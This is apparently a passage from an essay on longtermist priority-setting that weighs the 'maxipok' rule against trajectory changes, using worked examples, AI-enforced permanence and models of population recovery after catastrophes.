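| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

The existential impact of forming the government is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Following maxipok would mean forming the government, even though this makes the future worse by 4 units overall. On these assumptions, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5 percent.

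The example depends on the damage being limited to 5 percent. If the government had a 2 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed nearly all of the future's value, that chance would itself be an existential risk, and maxipok would reject the government too.

Under the formula, a gift that made every surviving future better by 1 part in 2 million would be worth about as much as B at its midpoint. Such a gift might support fairer rules for dividing resources in space, or institutions that stop one company or country from controlling advanced AI.

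### Whether surviving futures are almost equally good

Maxipok would be a reliable guide if trajectory impact were always small. The paper identifies an assumption that would make it small, which it calls dichotomy. Under dichotomy, nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and no action can move the future outside them. If the differences within each cluster are also small compared with the gap between them, only which cluster the future ends up in matters. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones.

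Bostrom has also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best one. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to change his mind. A more economic version of this idea is that private wants are easier to satisfy than moral ones, so the very rich people of the future would spend almost everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. But some private wants have no natural limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible. People can also have mistaken moral aims, such as filling the universe with temples to their god.

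Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good a future can be. The paper describes a world of 100 billion wonderfully happy people with no war and little suffering. Few people would exchange it for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. If the limit is not far above this world, many futures in which civilization survives might come close to it. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. With about 10²² star systems within reach, the worst future could outweigh the best so heavily that a tiny chance of it would make survival bad on average, which could turn this defense of maxipok into an argument for extinction.

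A third defense is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that futures without it are nearly worthless by comparison. Dostoevsky wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. The paper leaves the question open, which seems right because human experience is weak evidence about what minds in the distant future could feel.

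Even if one use of resources is far better than the rest, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that choose the best use hold 30 percent of resources, the future achieves about 30 percent of its potential, and raising their share to 31 percent improves it without preventing any catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter online version of the paper, replied that the differences among a vast number of groups would average out, so total value would be hard to influence. The reply holds if the groups develop independently, but an early treaty on who may settle space could affect all of them at once.

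### Replies in defense of the rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. The paper instead tests a strict claim, that in the most important decisions any act that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. A few counterexamples can refute this claim without showing that donors would do better under another rule. Before giving up maxipok, Cotton-Barratt would want practical guidance for finding better projects, not just an argument that they exist.

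He also finds a weaker form of dichotomy plausible, in which most lasting changes away from the best futures would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise achieve. Those changes would then count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that does not.

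Another commenter defended maxipok by arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last forever. This is a strong reason for governments to keep survival as a common goal. It matters less to a private donor, who doesn't need anyone's agreement to fund research on how to govern AI.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes working instead on "grand challenges", meaning events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. A donor using that standard has to estimate how good each surviving future would be, which maxipok does not require. Cotton-Barratt's demand for guidance is therefore fair, but it does not help maxipok in cases like the world government, where the description of the case already includes the loss of value.

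### Whether anything except extinction has lasting effects

Improving the future without preventing a catastrophe works only if the improvement lasts. *Past and future trajectory changes* calls such lasting improvements "sticky". Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives the main reason to doubt that many changes are sticky. The effects of human actions tend to fade within years or centuries, while extinction is permanent.

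The Forethought paper answers that advanced AI could make institutions permanent. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals had not changed. If the distances between stars make settled territory easy to defend, the first division of space might also last indefinitely. Hutchinson accepts that AI makes such permanence more likely, partly because dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. But new technology has also overturned many established powers, and she is unsure how to weigh the two considerations.

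MacAskill, who co-wrote the Forethought paper, replied to her with rough probabilities. He puts the chance that some event before 2100 prevents life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1 percent, and the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization at more than 50 percent. The first figure is low partly because he expects that an AI that took power from humanity would itself spread through space. These figures compare the events' likelihood, but a donor also needs to know how far donations can influence them. MacAskill grants that the effects are hard to predict, but he doesn't think this offsets the difference between the two probabilities.

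If only the end of civilization had lasting effects, the right rule would be narrower than maxipok. It would maximize the chance that a civilization descended from humanity survives, even one made up of AI systems that had replaced people. B could prevent human extinction and still achieve nothing by that rule if such a civilization would have survived without people.

Preventing extinction has lasting effects only if humanity doesn't die out soon afterwards from another cause. Hutchinson acknowledges this. A commenter on her essay argued that the usual reasons for expecting humanity to survive are also reasons to expect other changes to last. If settling space protects humanity from later disasters, it may also protect humanity's ideas and institutions.

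### Whether population recovers after a catastrophe

Parfit thought the step from losing 99 percent of people to losing everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to losing 99 percent, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. Alexandrie and Eden accept for the sake of argument that more good lives make the world better, but they question the assumption that the population would recover after anything short of extinction.

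They assume that governments care about people now alive and divide their safety budgets as well as possible, so that the last dollar saves as many present lives against one risk as against any other. A donor who also cares about future people can then compare risks by

(*W*ᵢ − *W*₀) / (*U*ᵢ − *U*₀).

Here *U* is the number of present lives and *W* the number of present and future lives. Both equal 1 if nothing happens and 0 after extinction. The subscript *i* marks their expected values after catastrophe *i*, and the subscript 0 marks their values without it. The ratio is the share of all lives lost divided by the share of present lives lost. For extinction it is 1. A catastrophe that killed 10 percent of people now and reduced all present and future lives by 2 percent would have a ratio of 0.2, so a dollar spent preventing it would do a fifth as much good. The ratio for a lesser catastrophe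 depends on how many children the survivors have. The next table shows this for a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but leaves land and factories intact.

| What determines family size | What happens afterwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources (the Malthusian model) | Survivors have more resources each, so they have more children and population recovers | Below 1 |
| Social norms | Families stay the same size, so population remains half of what it would have been | 1 |
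| Parents' income and the cost of their time (the Barro-Becker model) | Higher wages make time spent on children more expensive, so population can fall even further behind | Can exceed 1 |

If a war killed half the people and destroyed half the factories and natural resources, survivors would have as much per person as before and no economic reason to have larger families. Alexandrie explains in a summary of the work that none of the models predicts a recovery in this case.

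These models describe family decisions under particular conditions, and the argument works only if they hold for a very long time. If population eventually reached a limit set by land or energy, the effect of an earlier catastrophe would disappear. Population could reach such a limit if people who want many children pass on that preference and become a growing share of the population. But fertility is currently below replacement level in most high- and middle-income countries, so there is little sign of this happening.

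The assumption about governments is harder to accept. Shulman and Thornley argued that even a government that counts only its own living citizens should spend far more on preventing global catastrophes. If governments neglect extinction risk more than smaller disasters, the next dollar spent on reducing it may prevent more deaths, so preventing extinction could deserve priority even with a ratio of 1.

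The framework also treats each size of catastrophe as a separate risk with its own budget, but most real projects reduce several of these risks at once. Spending on pandemic preparedness, for example, makes mild epidemics, terrible ones and human extinction all less likely. This overlap makes it harder to show that preventing smaller catastrophes is better than preventing extinction, or the reverse.

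If the population never recovered from a catastrophe, survival would be a much less sharp threshold. Out of 80 billion future people, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity would prevent 40 billion from existing, one that killed 99 percent would prevent 79.2 billion, and extinction would prevent all 80 billion. The step from 99 to 100 percent, which Parfit thought mattered most, would then add only 0.8 billion to the loss. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of 99 percent can count as an existential catastrophe because it would drastically reduce humanity's potential. A permanent loss of 5 percent would still be an OK outcome, and a loss of 50 percent could be classed either way. Wherever a donor draws the line, maxipok gives full weight to a loss just beyond it and none to a slightly smaller one.

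In the same models, A can have a lasting effect. If social norms determine family size, saving 2,000 children makes every later generation larger by one part in 4 million, which adds 20,000 people to the 80 billion. Maxipok excludes this gain because it is a trajectory impact, but under expected utility it raises A's value to 22,000 lives, the same as lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 4 million. B must then lower the risk by that much to match A, instead of by the 1 in 44 million that was enough when A had no effect on later generations. At its midpoint, B is worth twice as much as A. If population is headed for a fixed limit, A's long-term gain disappears and B is worth 22 times as much as A.
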